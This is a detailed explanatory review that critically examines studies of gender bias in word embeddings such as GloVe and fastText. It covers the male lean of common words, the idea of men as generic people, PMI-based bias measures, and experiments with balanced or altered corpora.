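Nouns are the most common part of speech on every list. Verbs make up between 5% and 8% of each list, and whether they are more common on the male or the female side depends on the set of vectors and the number of words included. Among the first 10,000 words, GloVe has more verbs on the female side and fastText has more on the male side. Among the first 1,000, the pattern is reversed. In the body of the paper, the researchers limit their claim about verbs to fastText and say that GloVe shows no such difference beyond the first 1,000 words, but GloVe does show a difference there, in the opposite direction.

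The gender skew of adverbs also reverses between the two embeddings. Among the first 10,000 words, GloVe has almost three times as many adverbs on the female side as on the male side, but fastText has slightly more on the male side.

Only the finding about adjectives holds in both sets of vectors, and in fastText the gap is small. The finding may have little to do with how writers describe women. The researchers clustered the first thousand female words in GloVe, and about thirty of the adjectives are in the "beauty and appearance" cluster, including "elegant", "floral", "handmade", "sleek" and "trendy". Others are "creamy", "spicy", "cozy" and "luxurious". These words describe things like dresses, cakes and hotel rooms, so shopping and recipe pages would produce this result even if writers never described women more than men.

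The largest and most consistent difference is in the "other" category, which has more than twice as many male words as female words in both sets of vectors at 10,000. In GloVe, 677 of the 1,022 male words in this category are numbers, dates or measurements. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that this reflects an association of men with history and science. Sports results and technical specifications would explain it equally well, since sports and technology also have male clusters.

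The researchers also found more singular proper nouns among the male words in GloVe and more plural common nouns among the female words. They suggest that the language presents men more as individuals. The first 1,000 male words include 352 proper nouns, compared with 275 for the female words. Among the first 10,000, the counts are nearly equal, at 4,049 and 4,009, and in fastText the female words include about a thousand more proper nouns than the male words.

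Part-of-speech labelling may explain part of the problem. Programs such as Flair normally use the rest of the sentence to determine whether "fight" is a noun or a verb, but a vocabulary lists each word without a sentence around it.

In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) avoid this by taking each word's usual part of speech from an existing database. They scored 31,591 English words on a scale from female to male in twelve models, including GloVe, fastText and newer systems such as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They excluded function words, nouns for people and gendered words such as "waitress". On average, verbs were 0.18 standard deviations towards the male end and adverbs 0.22. Nouns for things were 0.12 towards the female end, and adjectives did not lean male.

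This supports Caliskan and colleagues on verbs and contradicts them on adverbs. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Guilbeault and Desikan used dictionary words instead of a full web vocabulary, and their GloVe vectors came from Wikipedia. They also rescaled the scores within each model before combining them, so their result shows that verbs are more male than other words, but not how many verbs fall on the male side of zero. Verbs and nouns for things differ by only about 0.29 standard deviations, so their scores overlap a great deal.

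Guilbeault and Desikan offer an explanation based on abstractness rather than on how often men are mentioned. Abstract words tend to lean male and concrete words female, which would fit the many words for clothes, foods and furnishings in the female clusters. But the average correlation for single words is only about 0.09, and adjectives are an exception because they are abstract but don't lean male.

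### Words near the technology companies

Because "big tech" was one of the male clusters, Caliskan and colleagues studied it separately. For each set of vectors, they found the 10,000 words with the highest average cosine similarity to the names of twelve companies, including Amazon, Google, Huawei and Microsoft. They used the 965 words on both lists as their big-tech vocabulary.

Of these words, 62% lean towards men. In GloVe, half have a male score of at least 0.20, and 24% have a female score of at least that size. In fastText, 19% have a large male score and 9% have a large female score. The researchers describe this as evidence of a masculine default in the industry that builds AI.

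However, words about technology companies may be no more male than other words of similar frequency. In GloVe overall, 65% of the 10,000 most frequent words lean male, as do 55% of the 100,000 most frequent, and the 62% for technology words falls between the two. The researchers did not compare the technology words with a matched set from another industry.

The list also includes names from outside the technology industry, such as Adidas, Coca-Cola, Nestlé, Pfizer, Starbucks and NASA, because the program looked for words near the names of large companies. Some names count several times. "Nvidia" appears in six capitalizations, and "Microsoft" appears in five capitalizations and three misspellings.

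### Pleasant, active and powerful words

The last test concerned emotional meaning. Psychologists have long described words on three scales: valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how active or exciting) and dominance (how much control or power it suggests). Caliskan and colleagues took a lexicon of about 20,000 English words that people had rated on all three scales and compared the ratings with the gender scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the words in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated. A positive correlation here means that female words tend to score higher on the scale.

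| | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Arousal | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Dominance | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Female words are on average slightly more pleasant, and male words slightly more active and powerful. The researchers relate the first result to the "women are wonderful" effect, a social psychology finding that people tend to view women more favourably than men. Pleasant words in the lexicon also tend to be powerful ones, with a correlation of 0.49. Gender is related to the two scales in opposite directions, so this correlation alone does not explain the gender differences.

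All six correlations are statistically significant, as even a tiny correlation would be with nearly 20,000 words. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. This share is 4% for the largest correlation, dominance in GloVe, and about 0.5% for valence in GloVe. Knowing that a word leans male therefore barely helps predict how much power people will associate with it.

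The correlations are mostly stronger among the most gendered words. For words with a score of at least 0.80 in either direction, the correlation reaches −0.28 for dominance in GloVe and 0.22 for valence in fastText. Some increase is expected when the middle of a range is removed, and even a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only 8% of the variation. The clusters may also explain part of this pattern, since "army", "king" and "champion" are words associated with power that belong to the topics of war, religion and sport.

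### Does this show that the web is mostly about men?

Caliskan and colleagues conclude that web corpora "consist primarily of content and contexts related to men". They argue that a group that appears more often will come to seem like the default, and cite psychological research showing that people judge a name to be more famous if they have seen it before, and like things more when they have seen them more often.

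That argument is about how often people come across men and women, but the study measured how many common words lie closer to a list of male words than to a list of female ones. The "frequency" in its title refers to how often words such as "game" and "power" occur, not how often men are mentioned. The study counted each word once, however often it occurs.

The proportion of words that lean male can differ from the proportion of sentences about men. If a corpus had 500 sentences about men and 500 about women, but the men played sport, fought wars and repaired engines while the women only cooked, more of the vocabulary would appear near "he", and most words could lean male. In a corpus with three sentences about men for every one about women, where both did exactly the same things, no word would lean either way if the vectors reflected only context.

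Valentini and colleagues also regard the surplus of male words in a corpus as a separate bias, which researchers can measure by counting. They argue that a measure of stereotypes should not depend on it.

Men may well dominate the web in the sense Caliskan and colleagues intend. Esiobu and colleagues counted more male than female pronouns in Common Crawl, which is much better evidence of this than the positions of the word vectors.

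The evidence for a masculine default is weaker still. Most of the words in the 77% do not refer to people, and a male lean in "the" or "engine" cannot show whether writers have a man in mind when they mention a person without giving a gender. General words such as "person", "people" and "someone" could show this, but Caliskan and colleagues did not examine them separately.

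## Do words for people in general lean towards men?

If English speakers treat men as the default person, words such as "person", "people" and "someone" should appear in contexts more like those of words for men than those of words for women. Bailey and colleagues tested this in the fastText vectors learned from the May 2017 Common Crawl. They also predicted that this default would affect stereotypes, with words for women linked to a narrower set of traits than words for men.

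### The word lists and the main result

The researchers used 30 words for people, 38 for women and 36 for men. The words for people include "individual", "humanity", "they" and "folks", and rarer ones such as "mortals" and "multitudes". The researchers built the gender lists from the dictionaries of a text-analysis program and removed words for narrow roles, such as "aunt". The lists therefore leave out "daughter" and "brother", which SC-WEAT uses. Six raters who did not know the hypothesis scored how well each word suited its list.

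For each of 30 words for people, the researchers averaged its cosine similarity to all the male words and, separately, to all the female words. Across the 30 words, the mean was 0.16 for the male words and 0.14 for the female words. The difference is 0.017 before rounding, or 0.465 standard deviations, which is close to a medium effect by Cohen's labels.

This number is not comparable to an SC-WEAT score, because Bailey and colleagues divide by how much the averages vary across the words for people.

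They then repeated the test with words that describe people. One list had 538 personality traits, such as "extroverted", and another had 178 traits from psychological studies of gender stereotypes. A third had 252 entries for verbs that take people as subjects or objects, such as "greet" and "kiss". All three sets of words lay closer to the male list. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations. It also includes the gaps from two checks in the *Supplementary online materials*, one that used GloVe vectors and one that left out "he", "his", "man" and similar words, along with their female counterparts.

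| Words tested | fastText | GloVe | fastText, words removed | GloVe, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words for people | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| 538 personality traits | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 178 stereotyped traits | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 252 verbs | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Because these words all refer to people, this is better evidence of a masculine default than the 77% of common GloVe words that lean male. But 65% of the thousand most common fastText words lean male, whatever they refer to. Bailey and colleagues did not test equally common words for, say, furniture or weather as a baseline, so we can't tell how much of the gap is specific to people. Some of it may be, since the raw gap is larger for words for people (0.017) than for the traits and verbs (0.009 to 0.013).

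### Stereotypes about women and men

Bailey and colleagues reasoned that if men stand for people in general, words for men should appear in contexts similar to those of words for any human trait, while words for women should lie closest to words for traits that people consider typical of women. Bailey said in Colgate University's *Language of the Common Man* (2022) that "we think of women specifically as women".

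To test this, the researchers needed to know which traits are stereotypical. Three raters agreed on the gender stereotype for 145 of the 538 personality traits, including "brave" and "logical" for men and "compassionate" and "gullible" for women. For the 178 other traits, earlier studies had collected ratings from thousands of people. The verbs came with labels based on whether they appear more with men ("kill") or with women ("giggle") in Wikipedia.

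In the next table, a positive number means the gender words are closer to the stereotypically male traits or verbs, and a negative number means they are closer to the stereotypically female ones.

| | fastText, words for men | fastText, words for women | GloVe, words for men | GloVe, words for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 0.06 | −0.34 | 0.07 | −0.35 |
| Stereotyped traits | 0.04 | −0.30 | −0.17 | −0.55 |
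| Verbs | −0.20 | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.66 |

Words for women were closer to the female traits and verbs every time, although two of the fastText results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.039 and p = 0.049). Words for men were not significantly closer to either the male or the female traits and verbs, except in GloVe, where they were also closer to the female verbs.

Psychologists usually find that stereotypes are symmetrical, with women seen as more compassionate than brave and men as the reverse. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the usual methods encourage this result. A survey may ask whether a trait is more true of women or of men, which invites people to divide the traits between the two, whereas most sentences on the web don't make that comparison.

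### Why the usual test misses the asymmetry

Earlier studies of word vectors could not have found this pattern, because they mostly used the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, the two-category relative of SC-WEAT. It takes each trait's similarity to words for men, subtracts its similarity to words for women, and then compares the result for male traits with the result for female traits. Here are two invented sets of average cosines:

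| | Men's words, male traits | Men's words, female traits | Women's words, male traits | Women's words, female traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Asymmetrical | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

In the first row, words for men are 0.01 closer to male traits than to female traits, and words for women are 0.01 closer to female traits. In the second, words for men are equally close to both, and words for women are 0.02 closer to female traits. WEAT gives the same result for both rows because in each, the difference between men's and women's words is 0.02 for male traits and zero for female traits, which makes the final difference 0.02. SC-WEAT would not distinguish the rows either, since it also subtracts one similarity from the other.

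Bailey and colleagues ran WEAT on their own word lists and found the usual gender stereotypes, with effect sizes of 0.57 to 0.67 in fastText and 0.73 to 0.89 in GloVe. They conclude that the stereotypes in these vectors are mostly about women, and that WEAT's double subtraction had hidden this.

However, an asymmetry like this can also appear when stereotypes are symmetrical, as long as the female traits are generally closer to gender words of either sex than the male traits are. In the example, the second row differs from the first only because the male traits are 0.01 further from *both* sets of gender words.

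The male and female word lists may differ in topic as well as gender. The male lists include "autonomous", "economical", "exempt" and "duplicate", which writers often use about machines, companies and rules. The female lists include "flirtatious", "giggle", "kiss" and "marry", which mostly appear in writing about people's private lives, where words for both men and women are common. This difference in topic would also explain why words for men in GloVe were closer to the female verbs, which the idea of men as generic people does not predict.

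Bailey and colleagues' main statistical evidence for the asymmetry is an interaction, which tests whether the preference for male over female traits differs between words for men and words for women. WEAT measures the same double difference, so a significant result confirms the stereotype but not the asymmetry. Testing the asymmetry would require checking whether the female traits are closer to gender words overall, and then whether this remains true among traits that writers use only for people.

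### Checks on the main result

The researchers preregistered the GloVe replication, recording their predictions and methods before running it. GloVe learns its vectors differently from fastText, so the male lean of words for people is not specific to one program. The replication is less independent in its data, since both sets of vectors were trained on text from Common Crawl. It also used the same word lists.

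Removing "he", "man" and similar words from the lists tested whether masculine generics explain the gap. If writers use "he" for any person, "he" and "person" will appear in similar contexts, and this convention alone could produce the gap. Without those words, the gap shrank slightly in fastText, from 0.47 to 0.43, and grew in GloVe, so it does not depend on having generics in the lists.

Masculine generics are still in the corpus, though. A sentence such as "a person should know his rights" puts "his" near "person", which affects the vector for "person" whether or not "his" is on a list. Words such as "gentleman" also appear near "his", so the vectors for "person" and "gentleman" become more alike. Bailey and colleagues accept that masculine generics may contribute to the bias in this wider sense, and suggest comparing languages that use them to different degrees.

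The researchers also checked whether the gap depended on their choice of words. Raters had given low scores for fit to some words for people, such as "multitudes" and "tribes", which could lean male because they are common in religious or historical writing. When the researchers gave more weight to words with high scores, the gap rose slightly, to 0.49 in fastText and 0.72 in GloVe. They also left out one word at a time and got similar results. This second check is weaker than it sounds, because the list contains "human", "humans", "humanity", "humankind" and "humanness", and leaving out one of them keeps the other four.

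In a permutation test, the researchers shuffled the 74 gender words between the two lists 10,000 times, so that "he" sometimes counted as a word for women. The real lists produced a larger gap than random lists would (p < 0.001). Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but any consistent difference between the male and female words, such as a difference in frequency, would also give a significant result.

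Finally, the researchers used vectors trained on biomedical research and clinical notes, and found "virtually the same amount" of bias. They take this as evidence that male writers are not solely responsible, because men probably wrote an even larger share of the biomedical text than of the web. The article reports no effect size and no count of authors in either corpus. The bias would also appear in both corpora if it came from the way programs learn vectors.

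### Are the male words more frequent?

Bailey and colleagues also considered whether the web contains more text about men. They report that words for men did not occur significantly more often than words for women in the corpus, and conclude that frequency cannot explain their result. This is surprising because male pronouns appear in almost twice as many Common Crawl documents as female pronouns.

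The explanation lies in how the researchers compared frequencies. They had no word counts, so they used ranks. According to the *Supplementary online materials*, the average rank was 35.39 for the male words and 39.50 for the female words, where 1 is the most frequent. These averages fit a ranking of the 74 gender words among themselves. Multiplying each average by the number of words in its list and adding the results gives 2,775, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 74. The ranks can't be positions in the full two-million-word vocabulary, because "laddie" and "girlhood" would be many thousands of places down.

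In a ranking like this, "laddie" counts as much as "he". If "he" became ten times more common, it could rise at most to first place, and the male list's average rank would barely change. The test shows whether a typical word on one list is more common than a typical word on the other. The reported statistic implies that the male word is more common in 760 of the 1,368 possible pairs of a male and a female word, or 56%, which is not significantly different from half. This result would be possible even if web text mentioned men twice as often as women.

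The ranks are more relevant to a different concern, that a word's frequency might distort its vector. Bailey and colleagues give every gender word equal weight when they average the cosines, so for this purpose "laddie" matters as much as "he". But ranks don't show how large each difference is. "He" could be one place above "she" whether it is 5% more common or three times as common.

For the GloVe replication, the researchers reused the fastText ranks, reasoning that both sets of vectors came from the same corpus. Both came from the same archive, but GloVe's text ends three years earlier. They could have used the order of GloVe's own vocabulary instead.

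Bailey and colleagues also argue that, even if words for women were rarer, this would only make their vectors less precise. In their view, the vectors would be systematically less similar to words for people only if the extra noise were "directional".

With cosines, however, random noise can have this effect. In a vector of 300 numbers, random noise is nearly at right angles to any given vector. Adding noise to a word's vector therefore makes it longer but barely changes its dot product with another vector, so the cosine moves towards zero. Noise half as long as the original vector would reduce a cosine of 0.16 to 0.16 / √1.25, or about 0.14, and this drop matches the gap between the male and female averages. There is no evidence that the vectors for women were that much noisier than those for men, but the argument does not rule it out.

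A more serious possibility is that frequency pushes vectors in a particular direction, as the male lean of frequent words in shuffled text suggests. In the check for masculine generics, however, removing "he", "she" and their other forms hardly changed the result in fastText, even though these words differ in frequency much more than most pairs of gender words do. Any effect of frequency would therefore have to come largely from the remaining words, such as "men" and "women" or "guy" and "gal".

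### Women as one thing, men as many

Bailey and Rachel Leshin have since developed the asymmetry into a broader argument in an opinion piece, *People think of women as one thing, men as many* (2026). According to Guilbeault and Desikan, Bailey and Leshin argue that when nothing draws attention to gender, people think of women as women but of men as generic people, and so associate men with a wider variety of things. This differs from a pair of opposite stereotypes, such as women being concrete and men abstract, which gives each gender its own fixed character.

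The opinion piece contains no new data, but Guilbeault and Desikan tested a version of the idea with Google Images. They collected up to 300 images for each of about 40,000 English words and used an AI model to list the objects in every image. They reasoned that if men are "many things", searches for more male-associated words should return a wider range of objects.

They did, but only slightly. After the researchers adjusted for the number of images, the correlation between the variety of objects and the share of male faces was 0.10. It was 0.09 when they measured gender association from text instead. Correlations of this size account for about 1% of the variation.

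Abstract words may explain part of the link, because they lean male and also return much more varied images. The test is also indirect, because it compares words such as "justice" and "spoon", whereas Bailey and Leshin's claim is about how people think of men and women. Comparing how varied images of men and images of women are would test that claim more directly.

Other researchers have studied how people categorise individual men and women. In two studies with 822 parent–child pairs, *Kids and Girls*, by Leshin, Benitez and colleagues (2025), examined the words parents use for boys and girls when talking to their children. The researchers conclude that parents convey a male default. In *Gender bias in visual categorization*, people who saw pictures of celebrities and pedestrians were more likely to categorise women by gender than they were to categorise men that way. For example, they tended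 to call Leonardo DiCaprio an "actor" but Angelina Jolie a "woman".

This kind of labelling could produce the pattern in the word vectors. If writers call a man "a person" or "a pedestrian" and a woman "a woman", the general words will mostly appear in descriptions of men, even when the text mentions women as often as men.

Women seem to share the association. In *Men as people, women as gendered*, Burkins, Kurdi and Bailey gave implicit association tests to 1,627 people across three studies. Both men and women tended to link "person" with men and "gender" with women. Participants also linked "person" with themselves more than with others, which, for women, conflicts with linking it to men. These results support Bailey and colleagues' view that the bias does not come from male writers alone, and are more direct evidence for it than the biomedical corpus.

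The male default may not extend to every group of people. *Multi-region investigation of 'man' as default in attitudes* (2025) surveyed more than 5,000 people in over 40 regions and compared their attitudes towards a group with those towards the men and women in it. Attitudes towards Black people and politicians were more closely related to attitudes towards the men in those groups. Attitudes towards White people were more closely related to attitudes towards White women, and there was no difference for East Asian people, police officers and criminals. The survey measured attitudes, not the meanings of words, but it suggests that a single average over "people", "folks" and "humanity" could hide large differences between the kinds of people these words bring to mind.

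## How can the number of mentions be separated from the way people are described?

A text can neglect women by rarely mentioning them, or it can mention them often but only in a few roles. Derner and colleagues cite a distinction between language that "ignores women" and language that "defines women narrowly", and their counts of Spanish text measure only the first. Measuring the second requires a score that does not change when someone adds sentences about men similar to those already in the corpus.

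One such score uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together to how often they would by chance. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, show how to turn PMI into a measure of gender bias computed from simple counts.

### Deriving the measure

Let x be a target word such as "doctor", A the list of female gender words and B the list of male ones. P(x) and P(A) are the probabilities of coming across x, or any word in A, at a random point in the text. P(x, A) is the probability of finding the two together, for example within ten words of each other. Then:

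PMI(x, A) = log [P(x, A) / (P(x) × P(A))]

If "doctor" had no connection with the female words, P(x, A) would equal P(x) × P(A), and the PMI would be log 1, which is 0.

Dividing P(x, A) by P(A) gives P(x|A), the probability of finding x near a word from A. This makes PMI(x, A) equal to log [P(x|A) / P(x)]. The bias measure is the difference between the female and the male PMI:

PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [P(x|A) / P(x)] − log [P(x|B) / P(x)] = log [P(x|A) / P(x|B)]

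P(x) cancels, so how common "doctor" is does not affect the result. The overall frequency of each gender cancels too, because P(x|A) and P(x|B) are rates. If every sentence about men appeared three times, "doctor" would occur near male words three times as often, but there would also be three times as many male words, so the rate would not change. As with SC-WEAT, a positive result means the word is more associated with women, and a negative result means it is more associated with men.

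The result is also easy to interpret. In the English Wikipedia of August 2014, "nurse" scores 1.316. Since e^1.316 is about 3.7, "nurse" is about 3.7 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male word.

Cosines do not cancel frequency in this way. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) prove this in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* for an idealised embedding that reproduces the corpus statistics exactly, comparing one male word with one female word. If "door" has the same PMI with "he" and "she", its vector has the same dot product with both. But a cosine also divides by the vectors' lengths, which depend on word frequency. "Door" therefore has equal cosines with "he" and "she" only if the two pronouns are equally common. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, this often goes unnoticed because pairs such as "man" and "woman" have roughly equal frequencies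 in most corpora. In Wikipedia, however, "he" is 3.4 times as common as "she".

### Two toy corpora

Suppose "doctor" occurs near "he" 90 times and near "she" 30 times in each of two small corpora, and each occurrence of either pronoun has at most one "doctor" near it.

| | "he" | "she" | Rate of "doctor" near "he" | Rate of "doctor" near "she" | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First corpus | 900 | 300 | 90/900 = 10% | 30/300 = 10% | log 1 = 0 |
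| Second corpus | 600 | 600 | 90/600 = 15% | 30/600 = 5% | log (1/3) ≈ −1.10 |

The first corpus has unequal representation but no stereotype: it contains three times as many mentions of men, but "doctor" is equally likely to appear with either pronoun. The second has equal representation and a stereotype. (Real programs divide by the number of neighbouring words rather than the number of pronouns. This makes no difference to the result if "he" and "she" have equally many neighbours on average.)

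Someone who only counted doctors would find 3 to 1 in both corpora, because that ratio is the product of two others:

"doctor" near "he" / "doctor" near "she" = ("he" / "she") × (rate near "he" / rate near "she")

This is 3 × 1 in the first corpus and 1 × 3 in the second. The Wikipedia figures from Tan and Celis can be split the same way. For stereotypically male occupations, the ratio of 5.8 to 1 is 3.4 × 1.7, where 3.4 reflects the greater number of sentences with male pronouns and 1.7 reflects the difference in rates. The factor of 1.7 corresponds to a score of about −0.54.

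*Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (Bordia and Bowman, 2019) uses a similar log ratio, but its published formula divides by the frequency of the gender words a second time, which undoes the cancellation. In the first toy corpus, this would give "doctor" a score of +1.10, a strong association with women, only because "she" is rarer than "he".

### What the counts leave out

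Rare words produce unreliable scores. Valentini and colleagues show that the measure is close to the logarithm of an odds ratio. For words that make up a small share of the neighbours, its standard error is approximately √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are how often the word occurs near female and male words. For the second toy corpus this is √(1/30 + 1/90), or 0.21, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.51 to −0.69. With a tenth as much text, the counts would be 3 and 9. The score would still be −1.10, but the interval would run from −2.41 to 0.21, so the apparent stereotype could be due to chance.

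Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they treat every occurrence as independent, although one long biography of a male doctor can supply dozens of them. If a word never occurs near a female word, the score is the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Valentini and colleagues avoid this in their later study by adding a small constant.

The measure also ignores synonyms. If "doctor" refers to men in a corpus and "physician" refers to women, the score for "doctor" will lean male even though both words name the same occupation. Researchers can add "physician" to the target list, but only if they anticipate the synonym.

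Embeddings also capture indirect associations. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "Toronto" and "Melbourne" have similar vectors because both appear in sentences about cities, whether or not they appear together. In the same way, an embedding can place "doctor" near "he" because "doctor" resembles "surgeon" and "surgeon" often occurs with "he". PMI counts only direct co-occurrences of "doctor" and "he", and it treats "he is a doctor" the same as "he called the doctor".

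Even so, PMI ranks words about as well as embeddings do. Valentini and colleagues compared the gender scores of occupations with women's share of those jobs in the United States. The correlation was 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for both GloVe and word2vec, another program for learning word vectors. For androgynous first names, it was 0.78 for PMI and 0.75 for the other two. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) argues that direct co-occurrence measures the bias in a corpus more accurately than vector similarity does. It proposes estimating the co-occurrences from an embedding to smooth out some of the noise in the raw counts.

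To test how much the indirect associations add, Ethayarajh and colleagues used Wikipedia and a measure based on dot products instead of cosines. For a perfect embedding, this measure would be proportional to the PMI difference, so they could compare a word's gender association in the text with its association in the word2vec vectors. The table gives the average size of the association, whether male or female.

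| | In the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 200 randomly chosen neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words with a gender by definition, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 |

The embedding made stereotyped words much more gendered than the text did, which the researchers attribute to indirect associations. The female lean of "nurse", for example, rose from 0.19 to 1.05. Neutral words did not become more gendered on average. This does not rule out that embeddings add a male lean to ordinary words, because the averages ignore whether a word leans male or female, and the test avoids the division by vector length that makes cosines depend on frequency.

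### Where does the masculine default belong?

The two toy corpora contain no masculine generics, so every "he" refers to a particular man. Suppose a third corpus has 600 sentences about individual men and 600 about individual women, and "doctor" appears in 10% of each group. If we add 300 sentences with a generic "he", such as "a good doctor knows when he is wrong", and 90 of them are about doctors, "he" now occurs 900 times, 150 of them near "doctor". The rate for "he" rises to 16.7%, and the measure falls to log(10/16.7), or about −0.51.

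The corpus still mentions as many individual men as women and describes them in the same way. Yet "he" is now 1.5 times as common as "she", and "doctor" appears to have a gender stereotype. If only 30 of the generic sentences had been about doctors, the rate would have stayed at 10%, and the default would have affected only the count of mentions. In practice, generic pronouns often follow nouns for roles, such as "the student" or "the applicant", so they probably affect both the count and the rate.

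Marked phrases such as "female doctor" pull the score the other way, toward female. This may be why "doctor" leans slightly female in Wikipedia's text by Ethayarajh and colleagues' measure, at 0.135 compared with 0.190 for "nurse". The measure averages over ten pairs of gender words, including "female" and "male", so marked phrases could have a large influence. Articles about women might also mention doctors more for other reasons, such as childbirth.

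A masculine default therefore can't be assigned to either quantity, and a PMI score of zero doesn't rule one out, so it has to be measured separately. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Learning Data Sets*, Leavy, Meaney and colleagues (2020) check separately for the presence of women, phrases such as "female lawyer", generics such as "mankind", and stereotypes. They applied these checks to articles from the British newspaper *The Guardian* and to 16,426 volumes of 19th-century fiction.

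The checks had different results. Judging by pronouns, women were more present in the fiction than in the newspaper, but the fiction used "female" 2.5 times as often as "male". In *The Guardian*, the female share of pronouns rose from 20% in 2009 to 30% in 2018. Over the same period, the share of "female" among all uses of "female" and "male" rose from 56% to 60%, which suggests that the newspaper was marking women more.

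But it was also mentioning women more. Relative to pronouns of the same gender, "female" was about 5.1 times as common as "male" in 2009 and 3.5 times as common in 2018, so by that standard the marking of women had become less lopsided. Leavy and colleagues also warn that articles about equality at work need phrases such as "female executives", so a count of marked phrases can rise because journalists are criticising the default. They suggest counting the occupations that writers mark equally often for both sexes.

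### Balancing the pronouns

Researchers can also test the two quantities by changing the text and training new vectors. The simplest change is to make male and female pronouns equally common. In *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) built a gender-balanced collection of 8,908 pairs of a name and an ambiguous pronoun from Wikipedia. They made it to test programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and balanced it so that the programs could not do well by favouring men.

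Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, trained fastText vectors on this collection (GAP) and compared them with existing vectors for news, Twitter posts and biomedical articles. They used WEAT, the test that compares two sets of target words, with eleven gender words per list. In the table, a positive effect size means that the first set of words is closer to the male words, and an asterisk marks statistically significant results.

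| | Google News | Twitter | PubMed, 2-word window | PubMed, 30-word window | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career or family | 1.37* | 1.31* | −0.42 | 0.67 | 1.44* |
| Maths or arts | 1.02* | 0.65 | −1.40 | −1.20 | 1.04 |
| Science or arts | 1.25* | 0.74 | −0.98 | −0.37 | 0.71 |
| Intelligence or appearance | 0.98* | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.36 | −0.64 |
| Strength or weakness | 0.89* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.72* | 0.77* |

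GAP changes how often each sex is mentioned but not how they are described. Men were associated with careers and women with families as strongly in GAP as in the news, as one would expect if stereotypes don't depend on how often each sex appears.

GAP is tiny, however, with a vocabulary of only 7,400 words. It lacks six of the eight maths words and 39 of the 50 words for intelligence and appearance, so the results of those tests mean little. The career and family test is the most trustworthy, because only two of its sixteen words are missing. Chaloner and Maldonado did not train vectors on an unbalanced Wikipedia sample of the same size, so we can't tell whether balancing the pronouns reduced the stereotype.

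The biomedical text had the weakest stereotypes, and in the maths and arts test the direction was reversed. But Bailey and colleagues found that words such as "person" leaned male about as much in biomedical vectors as in web vectors. Although the two teams used different vectors, their results fit the idea that a text can treat men as the standard case without the usual stereotypes. Window size also matters, because the same biomedical text scored as more stereotypical on all five tests when the program learned from 30 neighbouring words instead of two.

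None of this shows how balancing pronouns would affect the 77% of common GloVe words that lean male, because a shift towards men that was equal across the whole vocabulary would cancel out in WEAT.

### Removing documents

Another approach keeps the number of mentions nearly constant and changes the descriptions. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) examines which documents in a corpus contribute most to a stereotype. The study used 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 and a WEAT comparison of science and arts words. The original GloVe vectors had an effect size of 1.14, with science closer to men.

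Removing each article and training new vectors every time would take far too long, so the researchers estimated mathematically how losing an article's word pairs would shift the vectors of the test words. They then removed the articles with the largest estimated effects and trained new vectors to check. The estimates predicted the actual changes very accurately, with r² of at least 0.985.

Removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the association. Removing the top 10,000, less than 1%, also cut the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11, although the researchers had chosen the articles for their effect on GloVe. Removing random sets of 10,000 articles made no significant difference. Such small removals can hardly have changed the overall ratio of men to women, so the association must have changed because of the contexts in which they were mentioned.

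Most of the influential articles are unsurprising. Obituaries of male astronomers strengthened the association of science with men, and an article headed "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" weakened it. But some contained only synonyms of the science or arts words in the test, so direct counts would miss them. In a smaller experiment on Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten articles that appeared most biased according to a version of PMI reduced the effect size by 4%, while removing the ten selected by the researchers' own method reduced it by 40%.

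Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their respective lists. A few documents can greatly shift a rare word's vector, and WEAT weights that vector the same as any other. The experiment therefore partly shows how fragile the test is, and it does not show that a thousand articles created the newspaper's stereotype.

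The same weakness affects SC-WEAT, whose female list also includes "hers". In the Wikipedia corpus that Valentini and colleagues counted, "hers" occurs 5,706 times and "she" about 3.5 million times, yet each contributes an eighth of the female average. The common words behind the 77% have much more stable vectors than "astronomy", but each of their scores depends partly on "hers".

### Swapping the genders

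The most thorough change is to swap the men and women in the text. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a second copy of the corpus with gendered pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress" swapped. If the original has a sentence about a woman cleaning the kitchen, the copy has the same sentence about a man.

Adding the swapped copy changes both the number of mentions and the descriptions. In the first toy corpus, it brings "he" and "she" to 1,200 mentions each, with "doctor" near each of them 120 times. The second toy corpus ends up with the same numbers. If a bias disappears after swapping, the experiment can't show whether unequal mentions or unequal descriptions caused it.

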